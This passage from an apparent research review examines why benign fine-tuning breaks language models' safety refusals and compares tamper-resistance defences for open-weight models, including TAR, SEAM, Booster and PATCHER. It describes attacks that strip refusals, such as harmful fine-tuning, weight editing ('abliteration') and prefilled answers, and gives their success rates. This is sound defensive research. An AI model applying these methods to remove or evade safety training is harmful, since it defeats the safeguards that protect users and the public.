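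Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which brought its attack success rate (ASR) to zero, and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. The ASR rose to 85.7% for the model with less safety training and 59.6% for the one with more. When they forced each answer to begin with a refusal phrase, these rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1%. The change in how answers begin therefore accounts for nearly all the damage in the model with more safety training. The model with less still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests after the refusal phrase, so fine-tuning had changed more than the first tokens of its answers.

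The proposal also doesn't by itself explain why training on maths problems weakens safety so little, since their answers don't open with refusals either. The model may apply the openings it learns mainly to requests of a similar form. Most harmful test requests are instructions, like those in Alpaca, and few resemble word problems.

Another proposal is that refusals depend on a small set of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the main evidence, which comes from Wei and colleagues. They found that pruning about 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, made its safety collapse, whereas altering a random 3% had almost no effect. Changing a few weights is therefore enough to break refusals, but because Wei and colleagues picked those weights deliberately, their result doesn't establish whether ordinary fine-tuning changes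 them.

Suppose that refusals are sensitive to changes along only 1,000 independent directions in a model with 8 billion parameters. A random change to the parameters would put, on average, 1,000 ÷ 8 billion of its squared length into those directions, or about one part in 8 million. Ordinary fine-tuning should therefore miss them if its updates were random. Real updates are not random, and each of the remaining explanations gives a reason why they might hit the sensitive directions.

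### Conflicting gradients and similar data

The gradient-conflict explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the loss on a harmless example $x$, and $g_h$ the average gradient on a set of harmful examples. Training on $x$ with a small step size $\eta$ changes the harmful examples' loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_x \cdot g_h$$

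If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the harmful answers become more likely, even though $x$ contains nothing harmful. In 2024, He and colleagues used this relationship to pick out the most damaging examples in ordinary datasets. According to Fraser and colleagues, these examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

If such examples were the whole cause, removing them should preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. When they selected examples using He and colleagues' ranking, the attack success rate (ASR) was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. For the two versions of the model with extra safety training, the ASR fell from 83.0% to 54.2% and from 63.4% to 54.6%. A second ranking method gave smaller reductions in two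 of the three models and an increase in the third. Conflict therefore affects the amount of damage, but most of the damage remains when the most conflicting examples are avoided. The test does not entirely rule out gradient conflict as the cause, because even the least conflicting Alpaca examples may conflict to some degree.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples and recorded how its parameters changed, which gave them a "danger direction". They then tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and measured its movement along that direction throughout training. The model moved steadily in the danger direction, while its movement along a separately measured "safety direction" stayed near zero. Harmless training therefore changed the model in partly the same way as harmful training, but did not simply reverse its alignment training.

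The data-similarity explanation concerns the alignment data instead. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, the researchers aligned Llama-2 models themselves so that they could choose the safety examples. For each fine-tuning task, they selected the safety examples most similar to the task data, the least similar ones, or a random sample. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations. They hypothesized that refusals learned from a narrow range of data similar to the new task are easier to overwrite.

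On the two harmless tasks, Alpaca and dialogue summaries, models aligned on the least similar safety data were safer than those aligned on the most similar data in all eight comparisons. The largest gap was 10.3 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model on dialogue summaries, which gave harmful answers to 80.3% of requests with the most similar data and 70.0% with the least similar. But the models aligned on the most similar data were already less safe before fine-tuning, by about six points on average at that model size and amount of safety data. Most of the gaps are also smaller than the nine-point difference Fraser and colleagues found between seeds. Using more safety data helped more reliably than choosing dissimilar data. After Alpaca training, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 32.3% of requests when aligned on all 7,774 safety examples, compared with 39.7% for the best selection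 of 5,000.

The same paper also suggests that data is especially damaging to safety when its examples are alike. The researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples from a cluster of requests for lists. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to 56.3%. By comparison, the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method ranked closest to harmful data gave 40.7%, and 100 openly harmful examples gave 75.0%.

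### Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues argue that harmless training can damage refusals even if its gradient initially avoids every sensitive direction. They derive how much a given change in the parameters harms safety and how quickly training produces that change.

For the first part, let $\theta^*$ be the parameters before fine-tuning and $d = \theta - \theta^*$ the change since then. An alignment skill, such as refusing harmful requests, consists of a set of prompts with ideal answers. The safety loss $\Delta u$ is the average fall in the log-probability of those answers. If the original model already gives every ideal answer exactly the right probability, no small change can improve it. The loss then has zero slope at $d = 0$, just as a bowl is flat at its lowest point, and the first term that matters is quadratic:

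$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} F d, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the model's answer probabilities change when the parameters move in each direction. Suppose its value is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A move of 0.1 has an effect of 0.5 in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second. Springer and colleagues assume that a few directions have high values and the rest have little effect.

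The second part concerns movement over time. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. After a short training time $t$,

$$d(t) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

If $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. But the second term may have such a component, because moving the other parameters can change the gradient's direction.

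A model with two parameters illustrates how harmless data can weaken safety. Let $a$ affect only the new task, let refusals depend on $b$, and let the task loss be $-a - cab$, with both parameters starting at zero. At first, changing $b$ doesn't affect the task loss, so only $a$ grows, roughly as $t$, the training time. Once $a$ is above zero, increasing $b$ also lowers the task loss, so $b$ grows too, roughly as $ct^2/2$. If a change in $b$ reduces safety by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, safety falls by roughly $\lambda c^2 t^4/8$.

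The general result has the same form. Let $P$ pick out the sensitive directions, let $\gamma$ be the minimum strength of the curvature effect, $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the small initial overlap between the gradient and those directions. Then

$$\|F^{1/2}P\,d(t)\| \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

When the last two terms are negligible, putting this into the quadratic formula gives a safety loss of at least about $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. A loss of 0.001 after ten steps would become 0.016 after twenty and 0.256 after forty, if the approximation still held by then, so a smooth process could look like a sudden collapse. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, as in the gradient-conflict explanation, drift grows as $t$ and the loss as $t^2$, so doubling the time multiplies the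 loss by only four.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes a perfectly aligned model, but no real model is perfectly aligned; one model that Cao and colleagues tested answered 24% of harmful requests before any tuning. Springer and colleagues say that their main results also hold under weaker conditions. The derivation also assumes smooth, continuous gradient descent, and it covers only an early period whose length the theorem does not specify. It describes the log-probability of ideal answers, which need not change in proportion to ASR.

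Their experiments partly support this argument. The Fisher matrix, estimated from 100 safe answers, had a few large values followed by a steep decline. They also computed an overlap score, which applies the quadratic formula to the weight changes of a finished fine-tune, for two small models and seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. An important exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples picked by gradient matching, which raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale but had an overlap similar to that of ordinary data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

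Springer and colleagues did not measure the fourth-power growth, and they consider the curvature term too computationally demanding to calculate at present. Two of their LoRA runs on harmless data left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 1.10, no worse than before, although they describe degradation as unavoidable.

Other studies give indirect evidence on the timing. In the Dolly run of Wang and colleagues, safety fell slowly at first and then rapidly, as the fourth-power law would suggest. But movement along the danger direction was fastest at the start and slowed while safety was collapsing, whereas the law depends on drift that speeds up. The danger direction differs from the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix, so this is only weak evidence against the theory. Cao and colleagues found that harmful answers had risen by 9 points after 25 of 200 training steps and rose by 22 points in total.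 Growth as $t^4$ over the remaining steps would have multiplied the loss by 4,096. If there was a fourth-power phase, it was probably over within the first few dozen steps.

### Safety routing

Guo and colleagues argue instead that a model learns to represent harmful content during pre-training, and that alignment teaches it to map those representations to a refusal. In their account, harmless fine-tuning disrupts this mapping in the last layers but leaves the representations intact.

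They also used the Fisher matrix, but computed it separately for each part of the network. In the original model, the single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one weight matrix of the final layer, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. These results support the idea that refusals depend on few directions and show that fine-tuning also changes how sensitive refusals are.

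Next they decoded the model's hidden states into words layer by layer, as Zhang and colleagues did with Gemma 2. In the tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew in the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. They then copied hidden states from the safe model into the tuned one while it processed the same request. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words.

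That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The model converts its final state directly into the next word, so replacing that state would restore most of the preference no matter where in the network the change began. The ease of repair is better evidence that the model could still recognise harm. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to zero after tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. A model that had lost the ability to recognise harm would probably need more safety examples.

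Cao and colleagues provide the best test of whether tuned models still recognize harmful requests. For each original model, they trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read hidden states, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied these probes, without retraining, to all 138 tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, even one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. They scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time.

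The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the model begins its answer, where harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. In versions with weakened refusal, the gap between harmful and harmless requests, relative to their spread, was typically 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in versions that still refused. The gap tended to be smaller in versions that answered harmful requests more often, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all versions.

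These results support the general idea of routing but not the claim that the failure is confined to the last layers. The versions with weakened refusal began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

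### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, curvature could push the weights into sensitive directions, and those directions could be the ones that turn recognition of harm into a refusal. But the explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test.

The most direct test would be to save a model after every early training step and measure the log-probability of its refusals. If the fine-tuning gradient initially avoids the sensitive directions, the fourth-power law predicts that the drop in log-probability will grow sixteenfold each time training time doubles. Gradient conflict predicts that it will grow fourfold. The test would need many seeds and very small steps, because the early phase may be short.

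Researchers could also block movement along the sensitive directions throughout training. If those directions stay fixed, this should protect refusals under both explanations; in the two-parameter example, $b$ could no longer change. But Springer and colleagues expect the sensitive directions to rotate as the model changes, making protection based on a single early measurement less effective over time. That would weaken defences such as Safe LoRA, which relies on a safety subspace computed in advance.

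One could test the routing account by freezing the last layers during fine-tuning. If the failure starts in those layers, the model should still refuse. The probe results suggest that it would not, at least in models that begin to change by mid-network. Freezing the middle layers instead would show whether the change there causes the loss of refusals or only accompanies it.

None of the explanations easily explains why some models become safer again as training continues. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, and that both of their eight-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. In earlier experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five passes. The results may differ partly because the earlier study counted compliance, while the later one mainly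 used Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings. In one small model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored both ways, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose.

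## Defences built into a model before release, and how they hold up

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act: during alignment, during later fine-tuning, or afterwards. Whoever fine-tunes the model has to apply the last two kinds, and with a downloaded model that person may be the attacker. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build any protection into the weights before release. Fine-tuning services can also use built-in defences, which they apply once instead of in every customer's job.

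The first five defences build on ordinary safety training. Let $L_s(\theta)$ be the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, $L_h(\theta)$ the loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and $L_u(\theta)$ the loss on ordinary useful text. Safety training lowers $L_s$, and an attacker's fine-tuning lowers $L_h$.

### Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) aligned Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of task data and harmful examples. They measured how far this moved the model's embeddings of the alignment data, which are the vectors each layer computes and passes to the next. With more harmful examples in the mixture, the embeddings moved further and the model's answers became more harmful. Huang and colleagues concluded that this drift probably breaks the model's refusals, although the drift and the harmful answers could be separate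 effects of the same training.

Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when its embeddings shift:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ L_s(\theta, \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a disturbance to the embeddings of every layer, and $\rho$ limits its total size. The inner maximisation finds the disturbance that most damages the refusals, and the outer minimisation trains the model to refuse despite it. Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so Vaccine moves the embeddings along the gradient of the loss and scales the move to length $\rho$. With a gradient of (3, 4) and $\rho = 10$, the disturbance would be (6, 8). Each training step needs two passes through the model instead of one, which roughly doubles the training time.

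When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Vaccine modestly lowered the share of harmful answers, from 52.6% to 42.8%. At 20% harmful data, the reduction was only 3.4 percentage points. Even after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data, the Vaccine model answered 42.4% of the test requests harmfully. Huang and colleagues designed the method for fine-tuning services and expected the provider's filters to catch data with a large harmful share, but the owner of a downloaded model faces no such filter.

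Vaccine protects the refusals themselves. RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead tries to destroy the information in the model's embeddings that it would need to write harmful answers. In outline, it minimises

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \alpha\, D\big(z_h, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \beta L_h(\theta)$$

The first term preserves harmless behaviour. In the second, $z_h$ stands for the embeddings of harmful text, and $D$ measures how far their distribution is from Gaussian noise. The third raises the loss on harmful answers. If the method worked perfectly, the embeddings of a question about explosives and one about malware would both look like noise, and fine-tuning would have little information to use.

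In practice, RepNoise leaves enough in the model for fine-tuning to restore harmful behaviour. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, measured an average attack success rate of 74.5% across five fine-tuning attacks on a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B. The rate was 72.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary refusal training, though the different base models make this a loose comparison. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, offer an explanation based on plots of the gradients. In a RepNoise model, the gradients of harmful batches pointed in scattered directions but still overlapped with those of harmless batches. A single harmful step may therefore achieve little while many steps together still move the model towards compliance.

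Booster, a later method from the team behind Vaccine, penalises the progress that a harmful step would make. It minimises

$$L_s(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which one simulated step of length $\alpha$ would lower the harmful loss. A drop from 3.0 to 2.2 gives a penalty of $0.8\lambda$, while a drop from 3.0 to 2.9 gives $0.1\lambda$. Training therefore favours weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress at first. But the penalty covers only one step, which stays close to those weights, and a real attack may take hundreds or thousands of steps.

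### TAR and simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates a whole fine-tuning run. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round they fine-tune a copy of it on harmful data for 64 steps, which they call the inner loop. In the outer loop, they update the original so that the attacked copy would have behaved more safely. The objective is

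$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where the average runs over a set of simulated attackers. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy is unsafe. $L_{\text{retain}}$ combines the loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal states on that text.

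Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how every step of the simulated attack depends on the starting weights. TAR avoids this by treating the attack's total change to the weights, $\Delta = \text{attack}(\theta) - \theta$, as a constant. It computes the gradient at $\theta + \Delta$ and applies it to $\theta$.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's own loss, it learned to make that loss very high for only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout its run. They used entropy to suppress dangerous knowledge, and the DPO loss, with the refusal as the preferred answer, to protect refusals.

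TAR did far better at suppressing knowledge than at protecting refusals. On multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The TAR version averaged 35.2% after 26 different attacks, compared with 61.3% for the next best defence and 25% for guessing. Some parameter-efficient fine-tuning attacks still worked. For refusals, the average attack success rate across five attacks was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% without TAR. TAR also reduced the model's general performance in both uses. Accuracy on unrelated exam subjects fell by an average of 10.6 points in the knowledge experiments, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 in the refusal experiments.

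### SEAM's self-destructing models

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model instead of trying to block it. Let $g_h$ and $g_u$ be the gradients of $L_h$ and $L_u$. As in the gradient-conflict explanation, a step of size $\eta$ on harmful examples changes the loss on useful text by about $-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_u$. SEAM makes the product of the two gradients negative. Suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. Their product is then −3, and a step of size 0.01 raises the loss on useful text by 0.03. An attack of many steps could ruin the model. The full objective is

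$$-\log L_h(\theta) + \alpha L_s(\theta) + \beta \cos(g_h, g_u)$$

The first term moves the model further from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. The second keeps the refusals. Wang and colleagues found that it also preserves general ability; without it, their models performed close to random guessing. The cosine term sets the trap. Its gradient depends on second derivatives, which are too expensive to compute for billions of parameters, so they estimate the required products from two ordinary gradients at nearby points:

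$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \varepsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $v$ a direction and $\varepsilon$ a small number.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used SEAM to protect Llama-2-7B with seven categories of harmful content, then attacked it with other categories. The strongest of their five attacks raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 77.5% and hardly affected its average accuracy on four benchmarks. The SEAM model's harmfulness score fell to zero, but its benchmark accuracy dropped from 50.9% to 26.6% and its answers became useless.

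An attacker who destroys one copy of the model still has the original download and can try again more gently. The defence therefore works only if every attack is either too weak to make the model harmful or strong enough to ruin it. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its benchmark accuracy stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main series met both conditions, but the weakest attack in the experiment with unseen categories narrowly did, with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% accuracy. The undefended model's harmfulness under the same attack was much higher, at 27.1%, but the result suggests that gentle attacks should be tested as much as severe ones.

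### Filtering the pre-training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it, whereas safety training teaches a model not to reveal what it has learned. Hossain and colleagues call safeguards that filter the data "ignorance-based". If an attacker strips the refusals from a filtered model, it will produce answers but lack the knowledge to get them right. The attacker then has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is harder than removing refusals. Even with OpenAI's tools and budget, Wallace and colleagues added little dangerous skill to gpt-oss.

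In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. In the developers' own tests, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. They could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so an attacker who connects a filtered model to a search engine may recover part of what the filter removed.

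Filtering also suits only harms that depend on specialist knowledge, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, because a filter can look for that knowledge. Writing a threatening letter or a fraudulent email takes ordinary language skills, which no developer would remove. Because filtering happens before pre-training, a developer can't add it to a finished model without starting again. TAR's knowledge experiments were an attempt to get a similar result after pre-training, but they lowered accuracy in unrelated subjects by about ten points.

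An ASR based on refusals can't measure this kind of protection, since a model trained on filtered data may comply with a request but answer it incorrectly. The test has to measure how accurately the model answers after an attacker has tried to add the missing knowledge.

### TamperBench's common test

Developers tested these defences with different attacks, models and measures. Outside testers have often found the defences weaker than the developers did, and Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues on this point. Papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

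TamperBench tests every model with the same procedure. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights from the defences' developers. Of the nine attacks, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six trained it on harmful data in different forms, and one disturbed its internal representations while it was running. For each of the 189 pairs of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations, making about 7,600 runs. The search kept the configuration with the highest StrongREJECT score, as long as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had fallen by no more than 10% of its previous value.

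Without that cap, the search would favour attacks that badly damage the model's general capabilities. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B for maximum harmfulness, for example, cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Even with the cap, the worst attack on each of the 21 models produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended models of seven and eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches on two larger models gave 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so there was no sign that larger models were more resistant.

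TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than any other defence in this group. But even before an attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 0.18, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Around eight percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The questions have up to ten options, so 0.18 isn't far above guessing. StrongREJECT scores are also lower for vague or unconvincing answers, so part of the 0.12 may reflect a less capable model rather than a safer one.

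Another defence, CRL, trains the model to separate its representations of harmful and harmless text. After malicious attacks, the average score was 0.85 with or without CRL. After harmless fine-tuning, however, CRL lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26 and left MMLU-Pro accuracy about the same. That would be useful to a developer mainly worried about honest users weakening the refusals by accident.

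Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, its Instruct version and Qwen3-8B, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. Booster and three others ended within 0.04 of the undefended average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and malicious attacks still brought their average score to at least 0.70.

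Defences that expect a small amount of harmful data could look worse than they deserve in this test. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a weaker attack, with a short training run and very little harmful data, and also searched for the best settings for Booster and TAR. The gains were sometimes large:

| Model | Tuned defence | Weak attack, undefended | Weak attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
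| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

They searched again for the best weak attack after training each defence, so these gains are not due only to an attack tuned to the wrong model. But against the strong attack, no configuration of either defence brought the score below 0.82. Booster may therefore be useful to a fine-tuning service that already filters its customers' data and limits their training. It offers little protection once the weights are public, because the attacker decides how strong the attack is.

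### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both prepare a model for an attacker who uses gradients. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used two known methods to test whether an attacker needs to train at all. One edits the weights to remove an internal signal that the model uses when it refuses. The other supplies the beginning of an answer for the model to continue, which exploits the fact that refusals usually start in the first few tokens.

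Supplying the beginning had a small effect on the eight-billion-parameter model. Editing the weights was much more effective, especially against SEAM. It raised the ASR of a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2% to 73% on a set of requests called BeaverTails, and the ASR reached 93% and 96% on two other sets. The edit mostly avoided the loss of general ability that SEAM is designed to cause, with accuracy on MMLU falling only from 63.0% to 61.5%, presumably because it doesn't follow the harmful gradient that SEAM had tied to that ability.

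TAR held up better. Editing raised its ASR from 5% to 26% on BeaverTails and from 4% to 62% on AdvBench. The HarmBench results are hard to interpret because the TAR model already answered 29% of the requests before any attack, and the paper gives its rate after editing as 33% in one table and 77% in another. TAR again weakened the model, which scored 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the undefended version.

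These rates are for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues made dozens of edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it harmfully. When they instead chose a single version in advance, using separate requests, ASR on BeaverTails was still 58% for SEAM but 6% for TAR, barely above TAR's rate without an attack. The higher figures are relevant because an attacker can easily run many versions, but the gap between the two defences is wider when only one version is used.

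To counter this kind of edit, commonly called abliteration, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART works like TAR but simulates a different attack. In each training step, it edits a copy of the model to weaken its refusals, then updates the original to raise the edited copy's loss on harmful answers. A second loss term keeps the original model refusing. On Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, ART lowered the ASR after editing from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. The undefended model refused none of the harmless test requests, but with ART it refused 11%.

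For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kuo and colleagues compared editing with ordinary harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails:

| Defence | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after editing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART improves resistance to the attack it simulates but does not help against fine-tuning, while TAR helps mainly against fine-tuning. Combining them gives some protection against both, but even with the best combination the model answers 43% of harmful requests after one attack and 67% after the other. The fine-tuning column may understate SEAM's effect, because the comparison does not report how useful the attacked models remained. SEAM is meant to degrade the attacked model, so harmful answers of poor quality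 would be a partial success.

### Simulating longer attacks

If defences fail because the simulated attacks are too weak, making those attacks stronger might help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method for this called PATCHER. TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update of the defended model, which becomes very expensive as the attacks get longer. PATCHER runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights as an attack vector $\delta$, and reuses that vector for many defensive updates. These updates minimise

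$$\alpha L_s(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha) L_s(\theta)$$

so that the model learns to refuse both with and without the attack vector in its weights. The main version runs 15 rounds, each with a 300-step attack followed by 1,000 defensive steps. That makes 4,500 attack steps in total. Simulating a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defensive steps would take 4.5 million.

The paper supports this design with a bound on the error in the training gradient, relative to the size of the exact gradient for the real attack:

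$$\sigma \le \eta\big[M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $T_{\text{test}}$ and $T_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks. The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and $G$ bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term. Reusing the attack vector for $k$ steps adds an error proportional to $\eta^2 k$, which is small when the learning rate is small.

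The bound does not explain the experiments very well. ASR fell quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, and lengthening it further helped less. But the main test attack ran for more than 1,800 steps, so the increase from 50 to 300 closed only about an eighth of the gap in length that appears in the formula. The derivation also assumes that the real and simulated attacks use the same data and learning rate. Longer simulated attacks may help because they change the weights more realistically, whatever the length of the real attack.

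The reported gains are large at first sight. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, PATCHER lowered the average ASR over three sets of requests from 51.1%, with safety training alone, to 20.9%. However, those figures depend on one judging model, Qwen3-Max. The researchers had four other models judge the same experiment:

| Judge | Safety training alone | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
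| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |

PATCHER is ahead with every judge, but its lead shrinks from 30 points to between three and six. Its results also varied between random seeds by roughly as much as some of these gaps. A student checked 650 answers by hand, agreed with 108 of the 139 that Qwen3-Max had labelled harmful, and found 29 harmful answers it had missed. This supports using Qwen3-Max as a rough guide, but it doesn't settle which judge measures PATCHER's lead correctly, because the paper does not report the agreement separately for each defence.

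Other tests, all with Qwen3-Max as judge, show that the protection depends on how closely the attack resembles the simulated ones. Changing one ordinary training setting raised PATCHER's average ASR to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for safety training alone. When the attacker used the DPO loss, PATCHER's ASR was 42% and 45% in two versions of the attack, about the same as for safety training alone. With harmful data from a different source, ASR was 48% for PATCHER and 57% for safety training alone. The researchers suggest simulating attackers with other settings and losses, which seems sensible, though an attacker can still look for a setting or loss that the simulation left out.

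PATCHER therefore addresses part of the criticism in *TamperBench*. Longer simulated attacks can improve a defence while keeping computing time acceptable, at about 2.25 times that of ordinary safety training, and the model can still learn maths from later fine-tuning. PATCHER does not address the criticism from Kuo and colleagues, because it includes no test of editing the weights. It also reduced the success of three kinds of jailbreak prompt, so it may resist some weight editing, but only a direct test would show whether it does.

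### What a fair test requires

TAR's results vary widely depending on who runs the test. In Kuo and colleagues' comparison, it resisted fine-tuning better than the other four established defences. In the PATCHER experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was the worst, with an average ASR of 88%, well above that of safety training alone. The PATCHER researchers had trained that version themselves and shortened its training to match the budget of the other methods. For Llama 3 8B, they used weights released by TAR's developers, and TAR did slightly better than safety training alone, with an ASR of 74% against 77%. A fair comparison should use the developers' own weights where they exist, and otherwise tune the defence as carefully as the attack.

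The attacker in the test should know which defence the model has and be free to adapt to it, by searching over training settings, losses and data sources and by trying methods that need no training. Evaluators should report the worst result for the defence, because a real attacker will keep whichever attempt worked. At least some of the attacks should be new to the defence's developers. When Tamirisa and colleagues found new attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR, they added them to their tests. This is good practice during development, but it leaves fewer unseen attacks for the final test.

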